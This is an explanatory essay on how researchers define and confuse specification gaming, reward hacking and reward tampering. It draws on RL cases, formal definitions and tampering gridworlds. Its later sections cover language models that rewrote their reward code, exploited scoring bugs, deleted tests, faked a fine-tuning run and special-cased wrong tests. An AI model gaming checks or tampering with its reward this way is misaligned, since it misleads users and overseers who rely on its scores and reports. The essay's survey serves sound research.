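# Specification gaming, reward hacking and reward tampering: what the terms mean and how they are confused

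## What "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" first meant

Specification gaming, reward hacking and reward tampering are terms that AI safety researchers use when an AI system scores well on a task without doing what its designer or user wanted. The specification is whatever states or measures the task for the system, such as a scoring rule, a set of software tests or a written instruction. It seldom captures everything its author wanted, and a system that becomes very good at meeting it may do so in a way the author would reject. Researchers disagree about the boundaries between these terms. Some treat specification gaming and reward hacking as synonyms, others treat one as a kind of the other, and some do both in a single paper.

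Most of the early examples come from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error. The system, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game. A reward function, which is a rule or a piece of code, assigns each situation a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that the agent collects more reward over time. The intended task, which is what the designer wants done, affects training only through the reward function. When the intended task is hard to measure, designers reward a measurable proxy and hope that an agent that scores well on the proxy will also do the task well.

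In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a case where the reward did not match the intended goal. OpenAI had included the racing game CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for RL agents. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the race. The agent instead learned to steer into an isolated lagoon and turn in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way along the track and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

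The game counted the points correctly. The mistake was using the score as a proxy for racing, and Clark and Amodei regard such mistakes as hard to avoid because designers often cannot write down exactly what they want. The same proxy can also work in one environment and fail in another. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the track had no lagoon or the targets had been in slightly different places.

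### The 2016 definition

Reward hacking already had a definition when the boat race appeared. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems behind accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Two of them, negative side effects and reward hacking, start with a wrong objective function, the quantity that training is meant to increase. Negative side effects occur when the designer's objective covers one thing and leaves out the rest of the environment. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase on the way. In reward hacking, the objective has a clever and easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent".

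Their running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If it earns reward for an office free of messes, it might switch off its own vision, cover the messes with something it cannot see through, or hide from people who would tell it about new ones. Rewarding the robot for each mess it cleans is no better, since it could then make messes in order to clean them up. Amodei and colleagues trace such behaviour to six sources:

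- Partially observed goals. The robot has only imperfect sensors, so its designers reward it for what it sees, and with its eyes closed it sees no mess.
- Complicated systems. Long programs have more bugs than short ones, and in the same way a complex agent with many available strategies is more likely to have one that exploits the reward function.
- Abstract rewards. A reward that refers to an abstract concept may need a neural network to recognise the concept, and such a network can give absurdly high values to some inputs.
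- Goodhart's law, the economists' observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A robot's use of bleach may track how much it cleans, until bleach earns the reward and the robot pours it down the drain.
- Feedback loops. A system that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still, and a brief burst of clicks can turn into permanent dominance. Amodei and colleagues regard this as a special case of Goodhart's law.
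- Environmental embedding. Some physical thing, a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough reach could interfere with it. Later authors call this reward tampering.

This category is broader than the word "reward" suggests. Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking "a generalization of the wireheading problem". Wireheading is an older and looser name for an agent taking control of its own reward signal. Their detailed discussion opens with an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function (an error that lets a program write outside the memory reserved for it) and uses it to get extremely high reward. In that example, the designer may have chosen the right thing to reward but coded it badly.

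Amodei and colleagues also give an example of reward hacking that doesn't involve RL. A genetic algorithm breeds designs by keeping and varying the ones that do best on a fitness function, its measure of success. One was meant to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby PC. Their use of "reward hacking" was therefore not limited to RL agents, and they mention "formal rewards or objective functions" together.

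Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that wrong objectives have general causes, such as goals that the agent can only partly observe, and that research can address those causes. They rejected the view that each of these stories describes one designer's mistake, to be fixed by choosing a better objective next time. At the time, they had only a modest number of real cases to support their argument.

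### Krakovna's list and the 2020 definition

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, collected more cases in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), which merged lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. She defined specification gaming as generating a solution that "literally satisfies the stated objective" but does not solve the problem as the designer intended. The category includes, among other things, "reinforcement learning agents hacking the reward function" and "evolutionary algorithms gaming the fitness function". She conceded that it was somewhat vague, and limited it to behaviours that are clearly hacks, which excludes a boat that simply races badly.

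The list held 30 examples in April 2018. Contributors soon added 20 more, and by April 2020 it had about 60. Anyone can submit an example through a form. Krakovna puts the submissions into a common format, tidies the summaries, and decides whether each one fits the definition or is only surprising. People who blame the individual designer tend to respond to a single loophole by saying the designer can close it, but Krakovna has found that reply much harder to sustain against 50 examples. The list shows how many different forms gaming takes, but not how often it happens, since nobody submits the training runs that went as planned.

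The DeepMind post *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the most useful definition for comparison: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its everyday example is a student who copies a classmate's homework and earns marks for the right answers without learning anything.

The main technical example in *Specification gaming* is a robot arm with the task of stacking a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it, which put the bottom face on top. The post seems to say that the reward rose with height, so a reader asked why the agent had not placed the upturned block on the blue one, where its bottom face would have been higher still. Krakovna corrected the account in a comment under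 the post on the forum LessWrong. The agent received a fixed reward for grasping the block with its bottom face more than 3 cm up, so flipping the block earned as much as stacking it upside down and was easier to do.

The reward was a shaping reward, which designers add for intermediate steps when an agent would otherwise succeed too rarely to learn much. Ruling out the flip would have required at least two more conditions: the red block's top face had to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face had to be in line with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily forget one of these conditions, though each is obvious afterwards.

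Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the reward, any auxiliary rewards and the choice of training environment. One of their examples of specification gaming is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a simulator bug, hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. They count this as specification gaming because the designer had made a false assumption about the simulated physics. They also count an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but fooled a human judge by holding its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. In the same post, they list reward tampering as one of the challenges that a solution to specification gaming has to meet.

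Any definition that depends on the designer's intention can be hard to apply. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a pivotal move, now famous as Move 37, that no expert expected. The Lego flip was equally unexpected. Krakovna and colleagues place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum, but admit that they have no objective way of telling such solutions apart. Whether an odd solution is ingenious or a hack depends on what the designers wanted, which they do not always know in detail until they see the result.

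Recent work keeps the core of the definition but ties it less closely to training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines an action as having gamed the specification, "or 'hacked'", if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. That function need not be the one used to train the model, so the definition can also cover language models that cheat on a task given in a prompt.

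### Is reward hacking a kind of specification gaming?

In Krakovna's 2018 wording, reward hacking is a kind of specification gaming. RL agents hack reward functions, evolutionary algorithms game fitness functions, and specification gaming covers both. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar line. Its opening examples are the boat, an evolved circuit that listened in on nearby computers, and universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective and rise in the rankings. It then uses "reward hacking" for such failures in RL. With this usage, the words mean what they appear to mean. A university has no reward function, but it can game a ranking, which is a specification of sorts. However, the usage doesn't match the 2016 paper, which counted the evolved circuit as reward hacking.

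Other authors treat the terms as synonyms. Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, write that reward hacking is "also known as specification gaming", and define it as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". Yet one of their examples is CycleGAN, an image-translation system that has no reward in the RL sense. Researchers trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, with an objective that penalised differences between the original photograph and the reconstruction. A map can't show all the detail in a photograph, so the network learned to hide the detail in the map as a faint pattern invisible to people. For example, black dots on a white roof became plain grey on the map and reappeared in the reconstruction.

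CycleGAN does not strictly fit their definition, but it does fit the broader 2016 one. Treating the terms as synonyms reflects the fact that the mechanism is the same in every case. Some process of optimisation finds the gap between a measure and what people wanted from it, and it makes little difference whether the measure is a reward, a fitness function or a training loss. But this usage leaves no name for the RL cases alone, and the word "reward" leads readers to assume a training reward where there may be none. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* uses the two terms interchangeably because it holds that both have this problem, and it would rather separate behaviour that a training reward favoured from cheating on a task in a prompt.

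Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reverse Krakovna's order by treating specification gaming as a kind of reward hacking. They built detectors for six categories of reward hacking: specification gaming, reward tampering, proxy optimisation, objective misalignment, exploitation patterns (by which they mean the use of bugs in the environment) and wireheading. One practical argument for this division is that someone monitoring a training run needs different tools to detect an agent that exploits a scoring rule and an agent that alters the code behind it. Their wireheading detector accordingly checks for unauthorised access to the reward computation.

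Shihab and colleagues' categories are less distinct than their list implies, though. Their example of specification gaming is circling boats, and their example of proxy optimisation is systems that chase clicks at the expense of user satisfaction. But the score in the boat race was also a proxy, and Clark and Amodei told the story to make that point. The detectors also overlap, since one compares the proxy reward with performance on the true objective and the other tracks the correlation between the two. Shihab and colleagues also write that reward hacking is "also known as specification gaming", which cannot be right if specification gaming is only one of its six categories.

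How the two terms relate depends on how broadly reward hacking is defined. If it covers only RL, it is a subset of specification gaming. If it is as broad as Amodei and colleagues made it, the two terms mean nearly the same thing. Specification gaming is a subset of reward hacking only if it is narrowed to exclude bugs and tampering, both of which Krakovna and colleagues included in 2020. The first of these three usages loses the least, because it leaves a general term for the general problem and a specific one for RL.

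### A formal definition

Skalse and colleagues gave the RL sense a mathematical form. They compare two reward functions, one standing for the intended task (the true reward) and one for the proxy. Write J(π) for the return of a policy π, the total reward it can expect to earn, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

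J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

In a made-up example, a robot cleans an office with ten messes. The true reward is one point for each mess the robot removes. The proxy is one point for each mess that disappears from the robot's camera view. One policy removes six messes in a shift, and another throws sheets over nine and removes none.

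| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Remove six messes | 6 | 6 |
| Cover nine messes | 9 | 0 |

Switching from removing to covering raises the proxy return from 6 to 9 and lowers the true return from 6 to 0. The proxy is therefore hackable under the definition, even if no robot ever makes the switch.

Skalse and colleagues give a subtler example of a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic (1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (0), although the true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, provided that the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. Under that condition, raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

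That protection disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic with probability 0.5. Its expected return is 0.5 under the proxy, which counts only the attic and bedroom, and its true expected return is 1.5. A second policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, so its expected return is 0.6 on both measures. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return by 0.1 but lowers the true return by 0.9.

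The main theorem generalises this. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only when one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same return, or when both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case, the constant reward. A trivial proxy gives an agent nothing to learn from, and a proxy with the same ranking as the true reward is not really imperfect.

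The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Random choice allows small adjustments to those frequencies in any direction. Unless the true and proxy rewards favor the same adjustments, some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that come close to the best possible proxy return, or only policies that are almost free of randomness, doesn't prevent this, because small adjustments are still possible. Useful unhackable proxies are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite, such as the set of all policies that never act at random.

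Skalse and colleagues caution that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call their own definition arguably too strict. It does not distinguish a policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one from a policy that does the reverse. A reward for washing dishes therefore counts as a hackable proxy for human welfare if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, although a dishwashing robot would not find that policy in training. Finding out how often optimisation goes wrong takes experiments. Skalse's group cites a study by Pan and colleagues, also from 2022, in which training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

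The terminology remained unsettled even after the concept was defined mathematically. The paper has "Reward Hacking" in its title on the preprint server arXiv, but the version in the NeurIPS conference proceedings is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022). The abstract of that version still offers a formal definition of reward hacking. Other researchers use "reward gaming" more narrowly, to mean exploiting a badly designed reward function without changing it, and contrast it with reward tampering. Skalse and colleagues call that contrast "somewhat imprecise" and class tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

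## How reward tampering differs

The boat in CoastRunners scored points without altering the counter that recorded them. An agent that tampers interferes with the counter, or with some other part of the process that produces its reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists four parts of that process that an agent might interfere with. The paper is about agents that learn from a reward model, a reward function that developers train on human feedback instead of writing by hand. Most of the examples below are hypothetical, and most come from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021).

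- The feedback. A manufacturer sends wireless updates to an agent's reward function. The agent works out how to write its own update, which gives the maximum reward for everything.
- The observations. A reward function can judge only the information that reaches it. A self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.
- The code. Some versions of Super Mario have a real bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score.
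- The register, the place in the computer's memory that holds the reward. A very advanced system could take over the computer it runs on and write a high number there.

People can be part of the reward process too. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that directs traffic and earns reward for satisfying its users' preferences. It could give useful directions or nudge users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both earn high reward, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear line between them.

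Everitt and colleagues sort these cases into two types. In one, the agent tampers with its reward function by improperly influencing the function or the feedback that trains or updates it. Their definition relies on the user's assumption that the reward function will match the intended task, or come to match it, as long as certain conditions hold, such as nobody rewriting the source code. Tampering means causing one of those conditions to fail. An agent that hides from a user who is about to correct its reward function is therefore tampering, even if it never changes the code.

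The other type is tampering with the reward function's inputs. The function stays the same, but the agent changes how its observations relate to the facts that matter for the task. Some change is normal, since a robot sees different things when it turns its head. The change becomes tampering when it goes beyond the range the designer intended, for example when the robot puts a picture in front of its camera.

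### Two routes to a higher reward

Everitt and colleagues write the reward at time t as

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ).

Sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and Θₜ (theta) stands for the settings of the reward function R at that time. Θ\* stands for the settings that would reward the intended task. The agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), but the user would like it to receive R(Sₜ; Θ\*).

An action can raise the reward in two ways. It can change the state of the world, as when a robot delivers a parcel and earns the reward for delivery, or it can change the settings Θ so that the same state earns more. Users want the agent to change the state, because they benefit from the parcel and rarely from a change to Θ. Everitt and colleagues draw these causal routes as arrows in a diagram. The agent can gain by changing Θ only if a chain of arrows leads from an action through Θ to the reward, and even then it may not.

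Their main example is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the user wants only diamonds there. Θ consists of two numbers, the value of a rock and the value of a diamond. Each number has its own square on the board, and stepping on that square switches the number between +1 and −1. Both numbers start out wrong, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both.

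The reward for a given set of objects in the goal area then depends on the settings:

| Settings | One diamond | One diamond and one rock |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (rock +1, diamond −1) | −1 | 0 |
| After the user's correction (rock −1, diamond +1) | 1 | 0 |
| After tampering (both +1) | 1 | 2 |

The middle row shows the intended reward. Adding a rock to the diamond lowers the intended reward from 1 to 0, but under the tampered settings it raises the reward the agent receives from 1 to 2. The best policy for a standard RL agent is to set both numbers to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds.

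Everitt and colleagues propose changing which reward function the agent uses when it plans, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, and those will come from whatever function is in force later, so it can gain by changing the function. A "current-RF" agent (RF for reward function) scores every predicted future with the function in force when it chooses. At time k it adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θ stands for the function's settings. Suppose that diamonds now count +1 and rocks −1. A plan to switch the rocks to +1 and then collect them still scores −1 for each rock, because the agent judges the plan with the current function. The agent's actions cannot change Θₖ either, because those settings were already in place before it acted.

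This removes the incentive to improve the score by editing the function, but some current-RF agents gain an incentive to protect it. An agent may foresee that a corrected reward function would lead it to undo what it is now working for. In the gridworld, such an agent starts out valuing rocks, avoids the user and gathers rocks. This also counts as tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition. Their alternative is an agent that plans as if its current settings will guide all its later choices. It has no reason to avoid the user or step on the settings squares, and it ends up gathering diamonds. The result also requires that the reward function affect only the agent's own choices. If others can read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

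*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a 2019 post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, tested the idea on a different board with more rocks than diamonds. The agent could change the reward by pushing a word that described it, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. A standard RL agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks. The current-RF agent earned less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds.

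Current-RF planning would not have helped with the boat race. The score function favoured circling from the start, so an agent that used it to judge its plans would still circle. Leike and colleagues think that a more accurate reward model could in principle solve gaming, but that tampering may call for stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback.

### False inputs

In another version of the gridworld, the agent and its reward function share a view of four squares. Certain squares let the agent add fake diamonds to that view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. The reward function still uses the same rule, which rewards diamonds that appear in the goal area, so protecting the rule from changes would not prevent this tampering.

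One remedy, from Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. To predict what it would see after removing the pictures, the agent has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. A reward function based on those beliefs could ignore the fakes, but it would have to interpret the beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could game it by entering belief states that the function interprets incorrectly.

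Language models may already do something like this. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested several models on text versions of older gridworlds. In a gridworld about watering tomatoes, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 but only 3.41 on a hidden measure of the intended task. Çağatan and Zhao call the gap "consistent with exploiting the observation channel", which would be input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' terms. The paper uses "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably.

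The models may also not have understood the task, since the prompts showed the grid and the available actions but gave no objective. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model the goal of another game, a boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. The model still did worse than a reasoning model that wasn't told the goal, so unclear instructions do not fully explain the results.

### Is tampering a kind of gaming?

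Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into gaming and tampering, as does the 2019 post. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues listed tampering among the challenges in solving specification gaming, which makes tampering part of the gaming problem. But a year later, Everitt and colleagues wrote that tampering "excludes so-called 'gaming' of a reward function".

These statements come from overlapping groups. Tom Everitt is an author of all four works, and Ramana Kumar of three. The groups' views mostly stayed the same, but they used "gaming" in two senses. "Specification gaming" is a broad term that can include tampering. "Gaming a reward function" is narrower and means exploiting a bad function without changing it, so it excludes tampering.

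The 2021 paper supports this reading. It describes reward hacking and specification gaming as covering unintended reward "for any reason", and tampering as concerned only with influence on the reward process. It is less consistent about inputs. Its introduction excludes gaming, but it later calls input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", in which false information leads the reward function to give unintended reward. The exclusion therefore works for tampering with the function but not with its inputs, because an agent that feeds false information to an unchanged function both exploits a weakness in that function and interferes with the reward process.

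### The Q\*bert bug

Whether exploiting a bug counts as reward tampering can depend on the definition, as an example from the arcade game Q\*bert shows. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks on eight Atari games using an evolution strategy, which repeatedly makes randomly altered copies of a network, lets each copy play, and combines the best into the next version. One run on Q\*bert averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, while the best run of a competing algorithm averaged 12,775. The high-scoring network exploited a bug that makes the game's platforms blink and awards huge numbers of points.

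Krakovna later reviewed her list of examples and classed the boat race as gaming, because its designers had chosen the wrong thing to reward, and Q\*bert as tampering, because the implementation of its score had a bug. She also counted a reward function "embedded in the environment" as open to tampering. But she noted that nobody yet had a real example of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, which seemed to her qualitatively different from exploiting a bug.

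The 2019 post uses a different test for tampering, which is whether the agent "actively changes the reward function". The Q\*bert player changed no code. It brought the game into a situation where the existing program awarded far too many points, so by this test it was gaming. An agent that used the Super Mario bug to rewrite the score would be tampering. The 2021 definition doesn't settle these cases by itself, because the classification depends on which part of the environment one treats as the reward function and on what the designer assumed about it.

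The test in the 2019 post is more useful than Krakovna's for choosing a safeguard. A current-RF agent, which judges plans by its current reward function, would still exploit the Q\*bert bug because the faulty program would award the points from the start, but it would have no reason to rewrite the program. Krakovna's test helps developers decide whether to rethink what they reward or repair the code that computes the reward.

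### When the label depends on what the designer wrote down

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) makes this dependence explicit by comparing the reward that developers define on paper with the reward that reaches the training algorithm. In gaming, the AI does something bad that earns a high reward even on paper, while in tampering the reward on paper is low but the reward that reaches the algorithm is high.

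Roger and colleagues study measurement tampering, where an AI manipulates several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good. One of their datasets contains short computer programs about a diamond in a vault. Three measurements check whether the diamond is still there: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed description of the vault mentions a diamond. In one program, a robber takes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains, and other lines of code have rigged the shine reading and the description. All three checks therefore pass even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues wrote these manipulations themselves to test detection methods, so the dataset does not show that AI systems tamper with measurements on their own.

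The same behaviour in the vault case can be gaming or tampering, depending on the written reward. If the reward is "+1 if there appears to be a diamond in the vault", the AI has met it and the case is specification gaming. If it is "+1 if there is a diamond in the vault", the AI has corrupted the inputs and the case is reward tampering. Similarly, the Q\*bert case is gaming if the designer wrote "reward the score on the screen" and tampering if the designer wrote "reward the points earned under the rules". Some cases have no correct label because designers often don't write the reward down this exactly.

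The term "wireheading" is also used in different ways. It comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves and neglected food. Everitt and colleagues use it for tampering with the reward function's code or output. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) instead uses it for the subset of reward hacking that involves tampering with the observation channel, which is closer to Everitt's input tampering.

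Africa and Ting trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but an outside measure set the reward. On a summarisation task, Llama-3.1-8B learned to grade itself about 0.95 out of 1 while its measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With only the outside reward, its accuracy was about 0.20.

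If a model always earns 1 by giving itself the top grade, and honest work earns at most some smaller amount r, then giving itself the top grade gains it at least 1 − r. Self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward, but also by about 0.55 when they did not, so ordinary overconfidence accounted for much of the inflation.

It is debatable whether the models tampered with the reward. The researchers had used the grade as the reward, and the models supplied a high grade through the channel they had been given. This is gaming if the reward is described as the grade, and tampering if it is described as a good summary. Africa and Ting's preferred remedy, keeping a model from controlling its own reward signal, makes sense whichever term is used.

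### A language model that rewrote its reward

A 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, produced a much clearer case. They took "helpful-only" language models, which had not had the usual training to be harmless, and put them through a curriculum of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), which repeated the experiment with one task replaced, describes five steps in the original. The first was political sycophancy, where the model earned reward by agreeing with the user's politics. Next came flattery in a task involving tools, then two tasks in which the model could earn reward by falsifying a checklist of its work. In the last task, the model could edit the code that computed its reward. The researchers tested the models on this task but never trained them on it.

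*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models rewrote the code, in less than one percent of trials on tasks held out of training. Neither retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The result mattered because the models had gone from flattery to reward tampering without any training on tampering.

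Uuk and colleagues rate the study as weak evidence that AI systems will hack their rewards, mainly because a training sequence made of gameable tasks may never arise naturally. The experiment therefore shows that models can make this leap, but not how often they would in ordinary use. McKee-Reid and colleagues point to a related problem in their own version. A model could get a high reward on these tasks only by gaming them, so every high-reward answer the researchers selected for further training was an example of gaming. In realistic training, such examples would probably be a small fraction of the data.

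Their replication, on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, also suggests that the effect is fragile. With the standard training method, the model never tampered with its reward, and two of three runs stopped early because the gaming did not spread far enough for training to continue. When the model could reflect on failed attempts and try again while producing its training data, it tampered in two of three runs, though very rarely. Reflection without training never led to tampering.

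McKee-Reid and colleagues call reward tampering "an advanced form of specification gaming", while Everitt and colleagues would class it as tampering with the reward function. Both descriptions fit, but the rewritten function was never used to train the model that rewrote it, because the last task was only a test.

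## Cheating on a task without a training reward

By 2025, researchers were also using "reward hacking" for finished language models that cheat on tests. In a typical coding test, the model writes a program for a task given in a prompt, and an automatic check scores the program. Developers can also use such a check in RL training, where the score is the reward and they use it to update the model, but when they test a finished model, they only record the score and leave the model unchanged.

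METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, used the term this way in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). OpenAI's model o3 got impossibly high scores on some tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task's set-up. It cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. When METR asked o3 whether a plan of this kind fitted the user's intention, it answered no 10 times out of 10, so a simple misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain the cheating.

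Changing the instructions made little difference to how often o3 cheated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for several versions of a prompt. o3 cheated 80% of the time with the original wording, and still 80% of the time when "Please do not cheat" was added. When the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%. No version brought it below 70%.

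METR acknowledged in a footnote that it was using the term loosely, since the model receives no reward for its scores on these tests. It took the cheating as evidence that o3 had learned in training to cheat for higher reward, and that this behavior had carried over to tests resembling the training tasks.

### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to this usage in 2025 in *steve2152's Shortform*. He agreed that o3's lying and cheating were bad, but defined reward hacking, "a.k.a. specification gaming", as getting a high RL reward through strategies that whoever set up the reward did not want. The boat in CoastRunners fits this definition because circling earned it a high reward. Evolutionary algorithms have no RL reward, but their objective gives the unwanted result a high score.

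Byrnes could find no such objective when o3 deletes a unit test, a small automatic check on part of a program, while working for a user. The user's later verdict can't be the objective, because the user did not want cheating. The request to debug the program can't be the objective either, because deleting a test is not debugging. And if the prompt says "Don't cheat" and the model still cheats, it has done the opposite of what was specified.

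A commenter in the same thread argued that an evaluation score is also a specification. If a tester grades a program by running a file of tests, a program that cheats to pass them still gets a high score, whether or not anyone uses the score to train the model. The commenter imagined building a training environment for a friend, in which a model behaves badly and gets a high score. The commenter thought it would be odd to have to ask whether the friend had used the score for training before calling the behaviour specification gaming.

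This answers Byrnes when there is an evaluation. The commenter conceded much of Byrnes's point for cases where there is only a prompt, agreeing that it is often unclear what the proxy is and that a model that edits tests without fooling the user isn't gaming a specification. In the end, the commenter was inclined to use "specification gaming" for cheating an evaluation at any time, and to keep "reward hacking" mainly for RL training. That is close to Krakovna's 2018 usage, and it doesn't equate the two terms. Byrnes had rejected both because they were equated.

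Byrnes also worried that calling o3's behaviour "reward hacking" suggests that its training rewarded cheating. He thought this might or might not be true, and wanted people to state it as a hypothesis.

### A faulty reward without cheating

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation from task gaming. In misspecified-reward exploitation, a model in RL training earns high reward through behaviour that its developers would have preferred not to reward. Nobody can identify this from the behaviour alone, because it depends on the reward function used in training. In task gaming, a model cheats or takes shortcuts on a task given in a prompt. For example, METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it did. After a few failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy a reference model and add random noise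 to the copy's weights, so that it looked as if fine-tuning had taken place. An observer can recognise this as task gaming without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a faulty reward that did not lead to cheating. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words.

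The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also reused model outputs as examples for later training, which reinforced the pattern. None of this was task gaming, because a user who asked for help with a spreadsheet still got that help even if the answer included a goblin metaphor.

Because OpenAI had found the cause, it could remove the reward and filter creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins.

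### Cheating without a faulty reward

The opposite case, cheating without a training reward, is harder to produce because a model that cheats may have learned to do so from a reward nobody has examined. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to rule this out by training a model only on honest answers.

They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with their tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating its particular input as a special case. The experiment had three steps:

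1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that otherwise it would not be rewarded. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept honest ones. A language model screened the answers for cheating, and the researchers removed two or three more cheats that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples, but without the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

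After training, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same honest answers made the model cheat less.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. In half of the training examples, the model mentioned the tests. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it identified one as incorrect. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered writing a condition to get around the error, then wrote a correct program. Training on that example reinforced both the correct program and the habit of thinking about how to get around tests when the prompt had not suggested it.

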